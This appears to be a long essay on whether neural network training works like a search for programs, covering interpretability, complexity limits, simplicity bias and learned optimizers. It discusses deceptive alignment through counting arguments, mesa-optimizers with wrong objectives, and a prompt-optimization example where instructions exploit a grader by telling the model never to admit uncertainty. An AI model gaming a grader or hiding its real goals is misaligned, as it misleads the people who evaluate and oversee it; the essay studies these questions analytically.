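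This network was unusually easy to study. In a review of his own work attached to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says that people often overrate the result, which came from a small model and a clean mathematical task. The analysis also took a lot of manual work. Training can find other methods for the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes research by Zhong and colleagues in which some networks learned a different method, nicknamed "pizza", and some used several methods in parallel.

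Multiplication at first seemed less encouraging. Networks that multiply and take the remainder appeared to use many frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent mess to the mathematical tool that researchers had used to look for patterns. If you keep only the remainder after dividing by 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 9 is $3^2$ and 27 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17. Arranging the numbers by exponent instead of by size revealed the same kind of circles as before, so the network was orderly, but researchers had to know the right arrangement to see it.

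### From one example to a general claim

Furman also points to InceptionV1, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. Olah and colleagues found in 2020 that its early layers detect edges and textures and later layers combine these into larger features. One neuron that responds to dogs' heads gets input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The car detector gets input from neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object, much as a programmer calls one function from many places.

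Some of his evidence is indirect. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of image network on correct labels and on random ones. The network fitted both sets almost perfectly, but with correct labels it also did well on new pictures. Furman's explanation is that training favors short programs, and that random labels have none, so the network has to memorize them. He also observes that networks of different designs, trained on the same pictures, often develop internal features that a simple formula can convert from one network to the other. This would make sense if the networks were finding similar programs.

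Furman concedes that results as clean as the addition network are very rare, and that most networks look messy inside. He suggests that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. If neuroscientists studied an old games console by measuring its transistors, they would find single transistors that each help to keep the score, draw a character and play a sound. They might conclude that the machine had no orderly program, although it does. The multiplication result shows that researchers can miss a network's program in the same way. The analogy explains why a program might be hard to find, but it gives no reason to think that any particular messy network contains one.

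Furman also says the theory lacks two things. The first is a definition of a program in a network. The program can't just be the relation between inputs and outputs, because a memorized table and the circle method can give identical answers. Yet someone could smoothly change the weights of one network into those of the other, with no obvious point where one program became the other. The second is an explanation of how training finds simple programs, when its score doesn't measure simplicity and searching through programs usually takes exponential time. Furman hopes that singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that studies settings where some changes to the weights make no difference, will help with both.

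One reader with a doctorate in program synthesis objected to the name because "program synthesis" has for about 60 years meant practical techniques for generating programs from specifications and examples. The reader thought "program induction" would fit Furman's idea better. Furman replied that he chose "synthesis" because he expects gradient training to construct a program step by step, whereas "induction" suggests going through a list of programs. The reader answered that going through a list is a valid kind of program synthesis, and the first kind taught in a course by the reader's former adviser.

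Furman's distinction separates gradient training from Levin search, but not from genetic programming, which also builds on what it has already found. The reader's comparison is more useful. The reader expected networks to be about as modular as biological systems or evolved programs, which are "very modular, but also with a lot of crazy coupling and fragility". On that view, networks contain programs, but people will find them about as hard to follow as what other searches produce.

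### Whether the difficulty lies in the network or in the world

1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that language models are hard to read because of their subject matter, and that matrices are the most readable of the systems known to support general intelligence. Brains also support it, but their neurons fire at different times and their connection strengths are hard even to measure, whereas a researcher can read every number in a neural network and rerun it at will. 1a3orn compares people who call networks inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who gives up on Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, from which Kepler soon worked out the laws of planetary motion.

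Thane Ruthenis replied that the argument comes close to contradicting itself. If researchers work out that a group of neurons detects curves, they should be able to replace those neurons with ordinary curve-detecting code without changing the network's behaviour. If they could do this for every part, the whole network would become a high-level program. So anyone who expects people to understand networks must also expect a more abstract form to exist, and it makes sense to wish that engineers would build that form directly.

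1a3orn answered that a program can exist in a form that no search could find. Many neural networks have an exactly equivalent decision tree, but a search for decision trees might not find it before "the continents collide and the sun cools". Ruthenis objected that an interpretation is the algorithm that training found, not any equivalent program, so finding it should take no more compute than the training run.

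That limit applies to someone who trains a network and then translates it, but not to someone who searches for the code directly without gradients, which could take far more computation. Ruthenis expects people who understand a subject to design such programs faster than gradient descent can find them, but this is an argument for better theory rather than for program search. Another reader gave the idea some support, noting that programmers wrote quite good rules for judging chess positions by hand before neural networks replaced those rules.

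1a3orn's claim that the subject matter is to blame also goes a little too far. One reader agreed that more readable alternatives looked hopeless but stressed that networks add difficulties, such as superposition, and 1a3orn accepted the point. In superposition, a network stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. The multiplication network shows that even a subject people understand completely can look confusing in a network's weights.

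### Which way to move

Gradient training has a practical advantage over most searches through code. The program "if $x \leq y$ then $y$ else $x$" returns the larger of two numbers. Changing $\leq$ to $\geq$ makes it return the smaller one. There is no halfway point between the two symbols, so there is no slope to follow. In a network, by contrast, changing a weight from 1 to 1.01 usually changes the output only slightly.

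A program with 50 positions, each holding one of 20 symbols, has 950 neighbours that differ by one symbol. A search has to run these neighbours to find out which are better than the current program. If an improvement requires two changes at once, there are about 440,000 pairs to consider. Gradient training gets the slopes for all the weights with roughly the computation needed to run the network a few times. A language model can also suggest sensible changes to code, but it can do so because it learned about code through gradient training.

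Gradients don't always help. One reader of *Deep learning as program synthesis* described a task in which a network must say whether the number of "yes" answers to several easy image questions is odd. Getting one more question right doesn't help until the network gets all of them right. According to the reader, training failed beyond about four questions, but networks could handle up to 20 when the researchers also scored the answer to each question. Silva describes the same difficulty for program search.

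Furman gives an example where building more partial credit into the network's design wouldn't help. A large enough network can contain a pseudorandom generator, a short procedure whose output looks random. But gradient training can't in general find the generator from its output in a reasonable time, because if it could, it would break modern cryptography. A fast search through code would face the same barrier, so gradients speed up the search only when the problem has a suitable structure.

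### What fits into one pass

Training a large network is practical partly because thousands of processors can work on it at once, but this parallelism limits what the network can compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which run one after another, while the calculations within each layer run in parallel. A longer input adds calculations to each layer but doesn't add layers. A program with a loop, by contrast, can take as many steps as the input requires.

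Merrill and Sabharwal make this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) for transformers whose numerical precision, in digits, grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Everything such a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with the same number of layers for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. Each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than any real system uses.

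Addition and multiplication are in TC⁰, but complexity theorists generally believe that following a ball under one of five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps is not. A Python program can do this with a short loop. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle lists up to some length, but if the theorists are right, no single transformer can handle every length in one pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits for any design that people can train on a massive scale, because parallel training makes that scale possible. This qualifies Furman's hypothesis, which describes deep learning as a search through nearly all efficient programs. His description is reasonable if the network can grow deeper as the problem gets harder, but the language of a transformer's single pass is much narrower than Python. The theorem doesn't restrict a model that runs many passes in a row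 and uses the results of earlier ones. A narrower language also doesn't make a network readable, since TC⁰ includes everything that GPT-3 does in a single pass.

### A preference for simple functions

Furman's hypothesis also requires training to favour simple programs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They conclude that networks are biased towards simple functions strongly enough to offset the much larger number of complicated ones. Their 2023 preprint describes the experiments in detail.

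Mingard and colleagues used small networks that take in seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ such lists, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They measured a function's simplicity by how far its list of answers can be compressed. Almost all lists look random and hardly compress.

The researchers then set a network's weights at random 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than they would in a fair draw from all the lists. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions but roughly halves the chance of getting any particular one. These effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one.

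This preference has a large effect on learning. When Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, about $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fitted the training data perfectly. A function chosen at random from these would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The trained networks did much better, provided the correct function was simple. Starting with larger random weights weakened the preference, and the networks then made many more mistakes on simple functions. They were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely to produce one of the simplest functions than an average one, but this wasn't enough to make up for the number of complicated functions.

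Trained networks' preference for simple functions seems to come mostly from the network's design, not from gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues report that trained networks end up with roughly the same functions as networks with random weights that happen to fit the training data. The design therefore plays the part that the language plays in program search. Gradient descent does find these networks far faster than random guessing would. Levin search also favours simplicity, but it has to run all the other programs to do so.

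### What counting can show

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that counting the possible AI systems of each kind does little to predict which kind training will produce. They were answering the claim that training will probably produce systems that only pretend to share their designers' goals, because there are more possible systems of that kind. They argued that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never work on new data, because far more functions fail on new data than succeed.

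Mingard and colleagues' experiment illustrates this well, because $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the data and the network still reliably learned one of the few good ones. The argument also counts against Flint's claim that a search will return tangled code because most valid programs are tangled.

People who defend counting reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights instead of functions. A simple function corresponds to far more settings than a complicated one does, so someone who counts settings will correctly predict that networks work on new data. This seems right, and it means counting can be informative if each possibility is counted in proportion to how likely the search is to find it. A sceptic would then have to show that tangled networks take up most of the settings that fit the data, which is much harder than showing that most programs are tangled.

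Mingard and colleagues' results can't settle that question, because they measured the simplicity of a network's answers, not of how it computes them. For the addition task, a memorized table of all 12,769 answers and the circle method compute the same function, so they are equally simple by this measure.

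## Can people understand the programs that a search finds?

The three views first differ on what people can do with a program that a search has found. Several theorems limit how well anyone can analyse programs, but all of them are easy to overstate.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack. According to the theorem, no procedure can tell, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether the program has that property. "Returns 0 for some input" is such a property, but the theorem doesn't cover "has fewer than ten lines", which describes the program's code.

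Skalse's medical example shows why. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program ever recommends homeopathy. They could take any other program, Q, and write a new program that runs Q, ignores its output, and then recommends homeopathy. The new program recommends homeopathy only if Q finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether Q finishes. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program. The checker therefore can't exist. A similar argument works for every other property of what programs do.

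People can still analyse particular programs despite Rice's theorem. For instance, they can prove that Flint's simple sorting program works. The designers of a search can also use a checker that returns "yes", "no" or "don't know", and have the search discard every program that gets a "don't know". They will lose some good programs, but Rice's theorem doesn't determine how many.

Restricting the language can also make programs easier to understand, but guaranteeing that every program halts isn't enough by itself. For example, a short program can take an even number above 2, try all pairs of smaller primes, and return "yes" if some pair adds up to the number and "no" otherwise. This program always halts, but finding out whether it ever returns "no" means settling Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem from 1742.

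If the size of the input is also limited, a computer can in principle settle any such question by trying every input. A single pass through a language model meets these conditions, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem does apply to Python programs, which makes them harder to analyse than networks in principle. This difference doesn't help people study networks in practice, because there are too many inputs to try. GPT-3 accepts up to 2,048 pieces of text from a vocabulary of 50,257, which gives about $10^{9628}$ possible inputs.

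### Small programs that resist analysis

Research on the busy beaver problem comes close to showing how big a program has to be before people get stuck trying to understand it. Rice's theorem doesn't specify that size.

The programs are Turing machines, a mathematical model of a computer. A machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the most steps a machine with a given number of states can take on a blank tape before halting. The longest runs for one, two, three and four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps.

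A five-state machine has ten table entries, and each can be any of 21 instructions, including "halt". That makes about 16.7 trillion possible tables, so specifying one takes about 44 bits, almost the same as for one of Wolfram's colour tables. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this is the record, somebody had to prove that every machine still running after that many steps will run forever.

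An online collaboration, made up mostly of people without academic jobs, completed the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The computer fills in an entry of a machine's table only when the machine first needs it. For example, one machine moves right forever without leaving its first state. It uses only one of its ten entries, so it can stand for all 794 billion tables that share that entry. The computer also treats machines as the same if they differ only in the names of their states. These two steps leave 181,385,789 machines.

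The collaborators then wrote algorithms to prove that machines never halt. Most of these algorithms look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, contains no halting situation, and that the machine can never leave. For the machine that moves right forever, the set is every situation in which the machine is in its first state and the tape is blank. This method is abstract interpretation, which Mell and colleagues used to evaluate many programs at once.

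Only 13 machines needed individual proofs. Georgi Georgiev, a programmer known as Skelet, had singled out all 13 in 2003, and several have his nickname:

- Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than $10^{51}$ steps and then settles into a pattern that repeats every 8.5 billion steps. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need about $10^{35}$ years to reach the pattern, so researchers had to find shortcuts.
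- Skelet #10 runs two counters that write each number as a sum of Fibonacci numbers, such as 17 = 13 + 3 + 1. It would halt if the counters ever got out of step, which they never do.
- Skelet #17 keeps a list of numbers and would halt only if the first two were 0 and all the rest were even.

Xu (2024) proves in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that Skelet #17, which had "eluded all known attempts at classification", never halts. The program has ten table entries, but the computer-checked proof is almost 7,000 lines long. In July 2026, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the five-state proof into Lean, at first leaving out only Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. Proofs for both followed within two weeks, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026).

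It is encouraging that people eventually analyzed all the five-state machines, but this took 35 years from the discovery of the record-holder. For nearly all the machines, the result is a certificate from an algorithm rather than an explanation. The proof also shows only whether each machine halts when it starts on a blank tape.

People are still stuck on machines with six states. The best-known obstacle is Antihydra, a machine from 2024 whose behaviour comes down to a simple rule about whole numbers. The rule starts with 8 and replaces each even number n with 3n/2 and each odd number n with (3n − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303 and so on. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence has had more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The first ten terms include seven even numbers and three odd ones.

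Antihydra almost certainly never halts. Its score rises by two for each even number in its sequence and falls by one for each odd number, and it halts if the score drops below zero. After ten numbers, the score is 11. If odd and even numbers were as random as coin tosses, the score would tend to rise, and the chance of it ever dropping a point below its current level would be about 0.618. Halting would take 12 such drops, which has a probability of about 0.3%. Using a much longer stretch of the sequence, Blanchard and colleagues put the probability at 0.618 to the power of 1,073,720,885, a decimal with more than 224 million zeros. These estimates treat the sequence as random, which it isn't, and a proof would have to deal with a close relative of the Collatz conjecture.

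As of October 30, 2026, the halting of Antihydra and the six-state record were both open problems. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 1,303 of about 33 billion machines as undecided, or 608 if equivalent machines count once. The September edition of *TMBR* reports a clear rise in the number of machines solved, largely because of AI. Brubaker's *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* reports that researchers don't expect the answer soon, and Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove it. They also quote a 1990 prediction that nobody would ever prove the five-state record.

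People who understand how a program works can usually tell whether it halts. Antihydra is an exception, because a schoolchild can follow an explanation of how it works, but nobody can prove whether it will halt. Sometimes the answer comes from outside the program. Researchers have built a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so people have known since November 2026 that it never halts, which they wouldn't have learned by studying its table.

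These machines show that even a 44-bit program can be hard to analyse. They don't show that useful programs usually are. Someone who only needs a program that finishes can add a time limit, as with the Collatz loop.

### How short a good predictor can be

Wyeth cites a 2006 theorem by Legg about predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each digit before seeing it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits must be about $n$ bits long or longer.

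The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor can't learn. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the digits before it. Suppose the predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The first digit is then 1. The predictor guesses another 1, so the next digit is 0, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Most people would spot the pattern at once, but this predictor gets every digit wrong.

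A program that prints a sequence the predictor always gets wrong needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines to reverse its guesses. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the extra lines take 100, this sequence has complexity at most 1,100 bits, and the predictor can't learn it.

Predictors of about the minimum length exist. One such predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits, discards those that disagree with the data, and predicts whatever the first remaining program prints next. Some programs get stuck without printing the next digit, and no procedure can identify all of them. But if the predictor contains the number of programs that keep printing forever, it can wait until that many have printed the next digit before it predicts. Programs that stop printing can cause only a finite number of errors. The number takes about $n$ bits to write down, which is nearly all of the predictor's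 length.

The theorem limits the length of the learner before it sees any data, not what it can learn afterward. For example, a ten-line program can look for the shortest block of digits that, when repeated, fits the data so far. It will learn any repeating sequence, even one whose block is a million random digits. That sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, far more than the program's own complexity. A short program can therefore learn some very complex sequences, but it can't learn every sequence up to that level of complexity, and it fails on those designed to defeat it.

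This makes the theorem weak evidence for Wyeth's claim that a short, clear program will become unreadable as it learns. The ten-line program fills its memory with a million digits only because the data contained them, and its code stays as clear as it was before.

Legg also concluded that very general predictors exist, but that beyond some limit, nobody can prove from a fixed set of mathematical axioms that any particular predictor is so general. A proof that a predictor learns everything up to $n$ bits would also prove that it can't be made much shorter than $n$ bits. For any fixed set of axioms, there is a length beyond which nobody can use them to prove that a particular program has to be that long. As with Rice's theorem, this matters less if people need only a narrower guarantee.

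### Turning networks into programs

Searches have produced programs that nobody could follow, such as Langdon's million-node trees, and people have had similar trouble with evolved electronic circuits. More recent work has tried to use program search to make networks easier to understand.

MIPS, a system that Eric Michaud and colleagues described in 2024, trains a small network on a task and then converts the network to Python. The network is recurrent, which means it reads its input one item at a time and updates a memory after each one. A network that adds two binary numbers from right to left, for example, only has to store whether to carry a 1, so its memory states may form two clusters. MIPS looks for clusters like these, labels them with whole numbers, and records how each input moves the network from one to another. It then searches for a short formula that gives the same results.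 MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 didn't solve. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write the programs directly.

The tasks were small exercises that people already knew how to program. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) applied the idea to attention heads in language models. These are the parts of a transformer that compute weights for how much each word draws on the other words in the text. For each head, they recorded the weights on simple children's stories and showed the strongest ones to Claude Sonnet 4. Claude then wrote a Python function to predict the weights from the text alone, and could revise it once after seeing where it did best and worst. The final collection had 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150.

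Hayes and colleagues scored each program by how much its weights overlapped with the head's. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on the previous word and 20% on the first word, while the program puts all of its weight on the previous word. The score is the sum of the smaller weight for each word divided by the sum of the larger, which here is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best program for each head scored an average of 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for Llama-3B, the largest of the four models.

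These are good scores for short programs, but for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best-fitting program was one that Claude had written to explain a different head. Some heads evidently do similar things, so one general program can fit many of them. Still, anyone who relied on Claude's explanation of a particular head would usually have understood that head less well than they could have.

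Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs captured what the heads do for the model by replacing heads with programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with those the programs fitted best, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) by as little as 16% on average. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with 30–40% of their heads replaced.

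This is less impressive when compared with deleting the same heads. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did. On the multiple-choice questions, replacing and deleting heads gave similar results up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Many of the best-fitted heads mostly attend to the first word of the text, and the models can largely do without them. The programs did clearly better than deletion once the replacements included more important heads, and in GPT-2 and Llama-3B they gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level tested.

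Each program also explains only which words a head attends to. Learned weights still determine what the head does with those words and how the rest of the network behaves. The study shows that parts of a language model can be approximated in readable code, which supports Furman's hypothesis to some extent, but it doesn't yet provide a program for the whole model.

### Names and descriptions

DreamCoder doesn't name the functions it adds to its library, so a reader has to work out each one's purpose from its code, which may call other unnamed functions. LILO, which Gabriel Grand and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a step in which a language model writes a name and a short description for each new function, based on the function's code and examples of its use.

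Naming and describing the library's functions also helped LILO itself, because the language model it uses to propose programs then made better use of them. This is some evidence that the labels carried real information, as Wentworth's argument about labels requires. But a label good enough to help a language model pick a function may not be good enough for a person who needs to know exactly what the function does.

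Prompt optimization rewrites a language model's English instructions and keeps the versions that score well. When the score has a loophole, the search can produce instructions that spell out the exploit in plain English, as it has in some experiments. If a grader favours confident answers, for example, the winning instructions might include "never admit that you are unsure". Anyone who reads the instructions can see the problem, whereas gradient training could teach a model the same habit without leaving a written record. This advantage is limited because the model that follows the instructions is still a neural network, and a sentence may raise the score for reasons that have little to do with its apparent meaning.

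### Tests with human readers

Researchers often call a program interpretable because of the language it is written in. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) sets the more demanding standard that players should be able to understand a strategy well enough to improve their own game.

One chess system searches for logical rules. A person might write a rule describing a fork, a move after which one piece attacks two others at once. The system learned its own rules from 1,297 moves by beginners. According to the chess program Stockfish, the moves these rules recommended were closer to the beginners' moves than random moves were. Another system writes small programs in Karel, a teaching language for beginners in which programs move a robot around a grid. On a marker-collecting task, it did slightly better after trying 28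 programs than an earlier method did after trying 11,708.

Both languages are easy to read, but these results measure how well the strategies play and how quickly the systems find them. Krishnan and colleagues write that researchers have paid much less attention to how well players understand such strategies, and that it is unclear how to measure whether a strategy fits a player's way of thinking. They suggest indirect measures, such as program size and the number of separate ideas a reader has to keep in mind, which earlier work linked to interpretability. They leave it to future work to find out whether the strategies help people play better.

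Direct tests with human readers appear to be rare. Michaud and colleagues counted solved tasks, and Hayes and colleagues measured overlap and what happened when programs replaced heads. Neither study measured whether a person who has read the code can predict its output on new inputs. This wouldn't be hard to test. One group could study a program and another only examples of its behaviour, and both could then make predictions for the same new inputs. If the first group did no better, the code would be readable but not understandable. Without more such tests, claims that people can understand these programs rest mostly on how the code looks and on examples that the researchers chose.

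### More code than people can read

Even clear code takes time to read, and AI can now produce it faster than people can review it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. The code came mostly from AI coding tools, not from program search as such, but its reviewers, like people reviewing a program found by search, had to judge code that no colleague had written line by line.

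The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply that the number of changes with no human review rose roughly ninefold. AI reviewers took up much of the work, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

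This didn't lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so other companies may see smaller changes. Reviewers stopped reading because there was too much code for the people available, not because the code was unreadable. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval.

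When a search tests a million programs and returns only one, people can ignore the rest. Reading becomes a problem when searches are cheap enough to run all the time. Hayes and colleagues paid about $150 for their 1,664 programs. At five minutes each, one person would need about 139 hours to read them, or three and a half working weeks. Where people can write a specification, a proof can replace some of that reading. For the rest, they have to choose which programs to read or rely on another AI system to read for them.

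## Do searches for programs find programs that optimize?

Understanding a program is especially important when it runs its own search, because its behavior on new inputs depends on what it is searching for. Three claims about such programs are easy to confuse: that a search has found an optimizer, that the optimizer's objective differs from the score, and that the difference is dangerous. The introduction to the podcast AXRP's 2021 interview with Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, makes a similar distinction. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a maze program that heads for red objects instead of doors is an optimizer with the wrong objective, but it is harmless.

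### Conditions that favour a learned optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues give several conditions that should make a search more likely to find a learned optimizer. They support these with theoretical arguments rather than experiments, and few of the arguments depend on gradients.

One condition is that the tasks vary. A few fixed rules play Tic-Tac-Toe perfectly, so a search has no reason to return a program that looks ahead. Chess has too many positions for anyone to prepare a reply to each, and strong chess programs do look ahead. Hubinger and colleagues model this as a budget. Choosing the better half of a set of options takes one bit of selection. The original search can supply $P$ bits in total and has to prepare a program for $N$ tasks that have nothing in common. It can spend $f(x)$ bits on finding an optimizer that supplies $x$ bits of its own on every task. Each task then gets

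$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose the budget is 1,000 bits, and an optimizer takes 400 bits to find and supplies 20 bits per task. With 10 tasks, each gets 100 bits without the optimizer and 80 with it, so the optimizer isn't worth finding. With 100 tasks, each gets 10 bits without it and 26 with it. The two amounts are equal at 20 tasks. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but the formula would be the same for a search that used mutation or enumeration instead of gradients.

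The language also has to be able to express an optimizer. A table that stores a separate answer for each input can never be one. Memory helps because a program that can store intermediate results can carry out a longer search. Python has loops and variables, so it is better able to express optimizers than a single pass through a transformer or genetic programming without loops.

A search may also be more likely to find a program that optimizes if it prefers short programs. A program can solve a long maze by listing every turn, but a general method for finding paths may take less code than the list. A search that prefers short programs might therefore return a path-finder even if it tests programs on only one maze. Many program searches favour short programs explicitly, whereas gradient training's preference for simple functions comes mostly from the network's design. Hubinger and colleagues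 expect more pressure towards brevity when a search selects a compact description that then produces the finished system. Evolution, for example, selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a search over network designs might work similarly.

The search also has to be able to reach the optimizer. A partly built path-finder usually finds no paths, so a method that moves by small improvements may never assemble a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues mention both genetic algorithms and gradient descent in connection with this problem. Levin search doesn't have this problem, because it tries every short program whether or not similar programs score well. A language model can also avoid it by proposing a complete path-finder at once.

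### How much to charge for time

The last condition is how the search treats running time, which can strongly affect which program it finds. Suppose a maze has 1,000 squares. One program stores the right direction for each square, using two bits per square, or 2,000 bits in all, and looks up a move in 10 steps. The other is only 300 bits long, but it takes 10,000 steps per move because it searches for a route to the exit each time. Both always move correctly, so they get the same score for correct moves.

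| Cost of a program | Table of moves | Path-finder | Cheaper program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 2,000 | 300 | Path-finder |
| Length plus $\log_2$ of the number of steps | about 2,003 | about 313 | Path-finder |
| Length plus one bit per step | 2,010 | 10,300 | Table of moves |

The second row scores programs by Levin's measure. Levin search takes roughly $2^l \cdot t$ steps to find a program of $l$ bits that runs for $t$ steps, and the measure is the logarithm of that, $l + \log_2 t$. Doubling a program's running time adds only one bit, so the path-finder would have to run for about $2^{1703}$ steps before the table scored lower. If every step added one bit instead, the table would score lower. The two programs score the same at about 0.17 bits per step, or one bit for every six steps.

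Instead of penalizing programs for running time, designers can limit it. If the program has to choose each move within 1,000 steps, the path-finder takes too long to be useful, however short its code is. A transformer has such a limit on each pass because it has a fixed number of layers. People who search for code can choose whether to impose one.

The effect of a time penalty also depends on the variety of tasks. For six mazes of the same size, the table needs about 12,000 bits, while the path-finder still needs 300 because it reads whichever maze it is given. The path-finder then has the lower total even if each step adds one bit. A penalty that excludes optimizers on a narrow task may therefore fail to exclude them when the search covers more tasks.

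### Learning algorithms from empty programs

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a search that started with empty programs and found learning algorithms. Each program has three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict gives an answer for an example, and Learn runs after the program receives the correct answer. The researchers supplied 65 operations of the kind people learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a constant. They left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

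At each step, the search picks a few programs at random, usually ten, copies the best one with a random change, and discards the oldest program in the population. A change can add or remove an instruction, alter part of one, or rewrite a whole function at random. Good programs are very rare in this space. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship, with the programs' length fixed and the operations limited to the necessary ones, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method.

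In the most informative experiment, small neural networks with random weights supplied the correct answers. When the search used only one such network, it found a program with that network's weights written into it as constants. When it used 100 different networks, no single set of weights could fit them all, and the search found a program that learns new weights for each task by gradient descent. Its Learn function calculates the error, works out how much each layer contributed to it, and adjusts the weights of both layers. This difference follows from Hubinger and colleagues' argument about varied tasks. However, the researchers had again restricted the program's length and operations, this time to those of a small neural network, which made the solution much easier to find.

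They then removed most of these restrictions and searched for programs that distinguish two kinds of object in small pictures. The search used 10,000 processes, and runs typically took five days. In 13 of 20 experiments, it found a program that did better than a simple neural network trained by gradient descent. The best program scored 84.1% on new full-size pictures, compared with 82.2% for the network. The program also calculates gradients, but it adds random noise to the input and scales every gradient to the same length.

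The search also adapted its learning algorithms to the amount of data and training time. When Real and colleagues started it from a working neural network and gave it 80 training examples, it added noise inside the network in 8 of 30 runs, compared with none when it had 800 examples. When training had to be quick, it found a way to shrink the learning steps over time in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 when there was more time.

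These experiments show that random mutation can find an optimizer without gradients guiding the search. But the researchers were looking for a learner, so they supplied a function called Learn, ran it after each training example, and scored the program on examples it hadn't seen. Hubinger and colleagues set aside cases like this, where people ask for an optimizer and get one. The evolved code reduces prediction errors, which the score also measures, so the experiments provide no evidence of an unwanted objective.

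The researchers also wrote the code that runs Learn repeatedly. The evolved programs contain no loops, and each run of Learn makes one adjustment. In a language with loops, a search could find a complete optimizer that didn't need this outer code, but it would have to find the loop as well.

To recognize the algorithm, Real and colleagues used software to remove redundant instructions and looked for pieces of code that appeared in several independent runs. They then deleted these pieces, or inserted them into simpler programs, to see what changed. They compare this to how biologists study a gene by knocking it out.

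### Lion and later optimizers

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used a similar search to find a better way to train neural networks. They started from AdamW, a standard training algorithm, and gave the search 45 mathematical functions to use. Adding loops and conditions didn't improve the results. The best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW, while evolutionary search found several improvements. The full search took about 3,000 days of computing time, spread over many of Google's AI chips.

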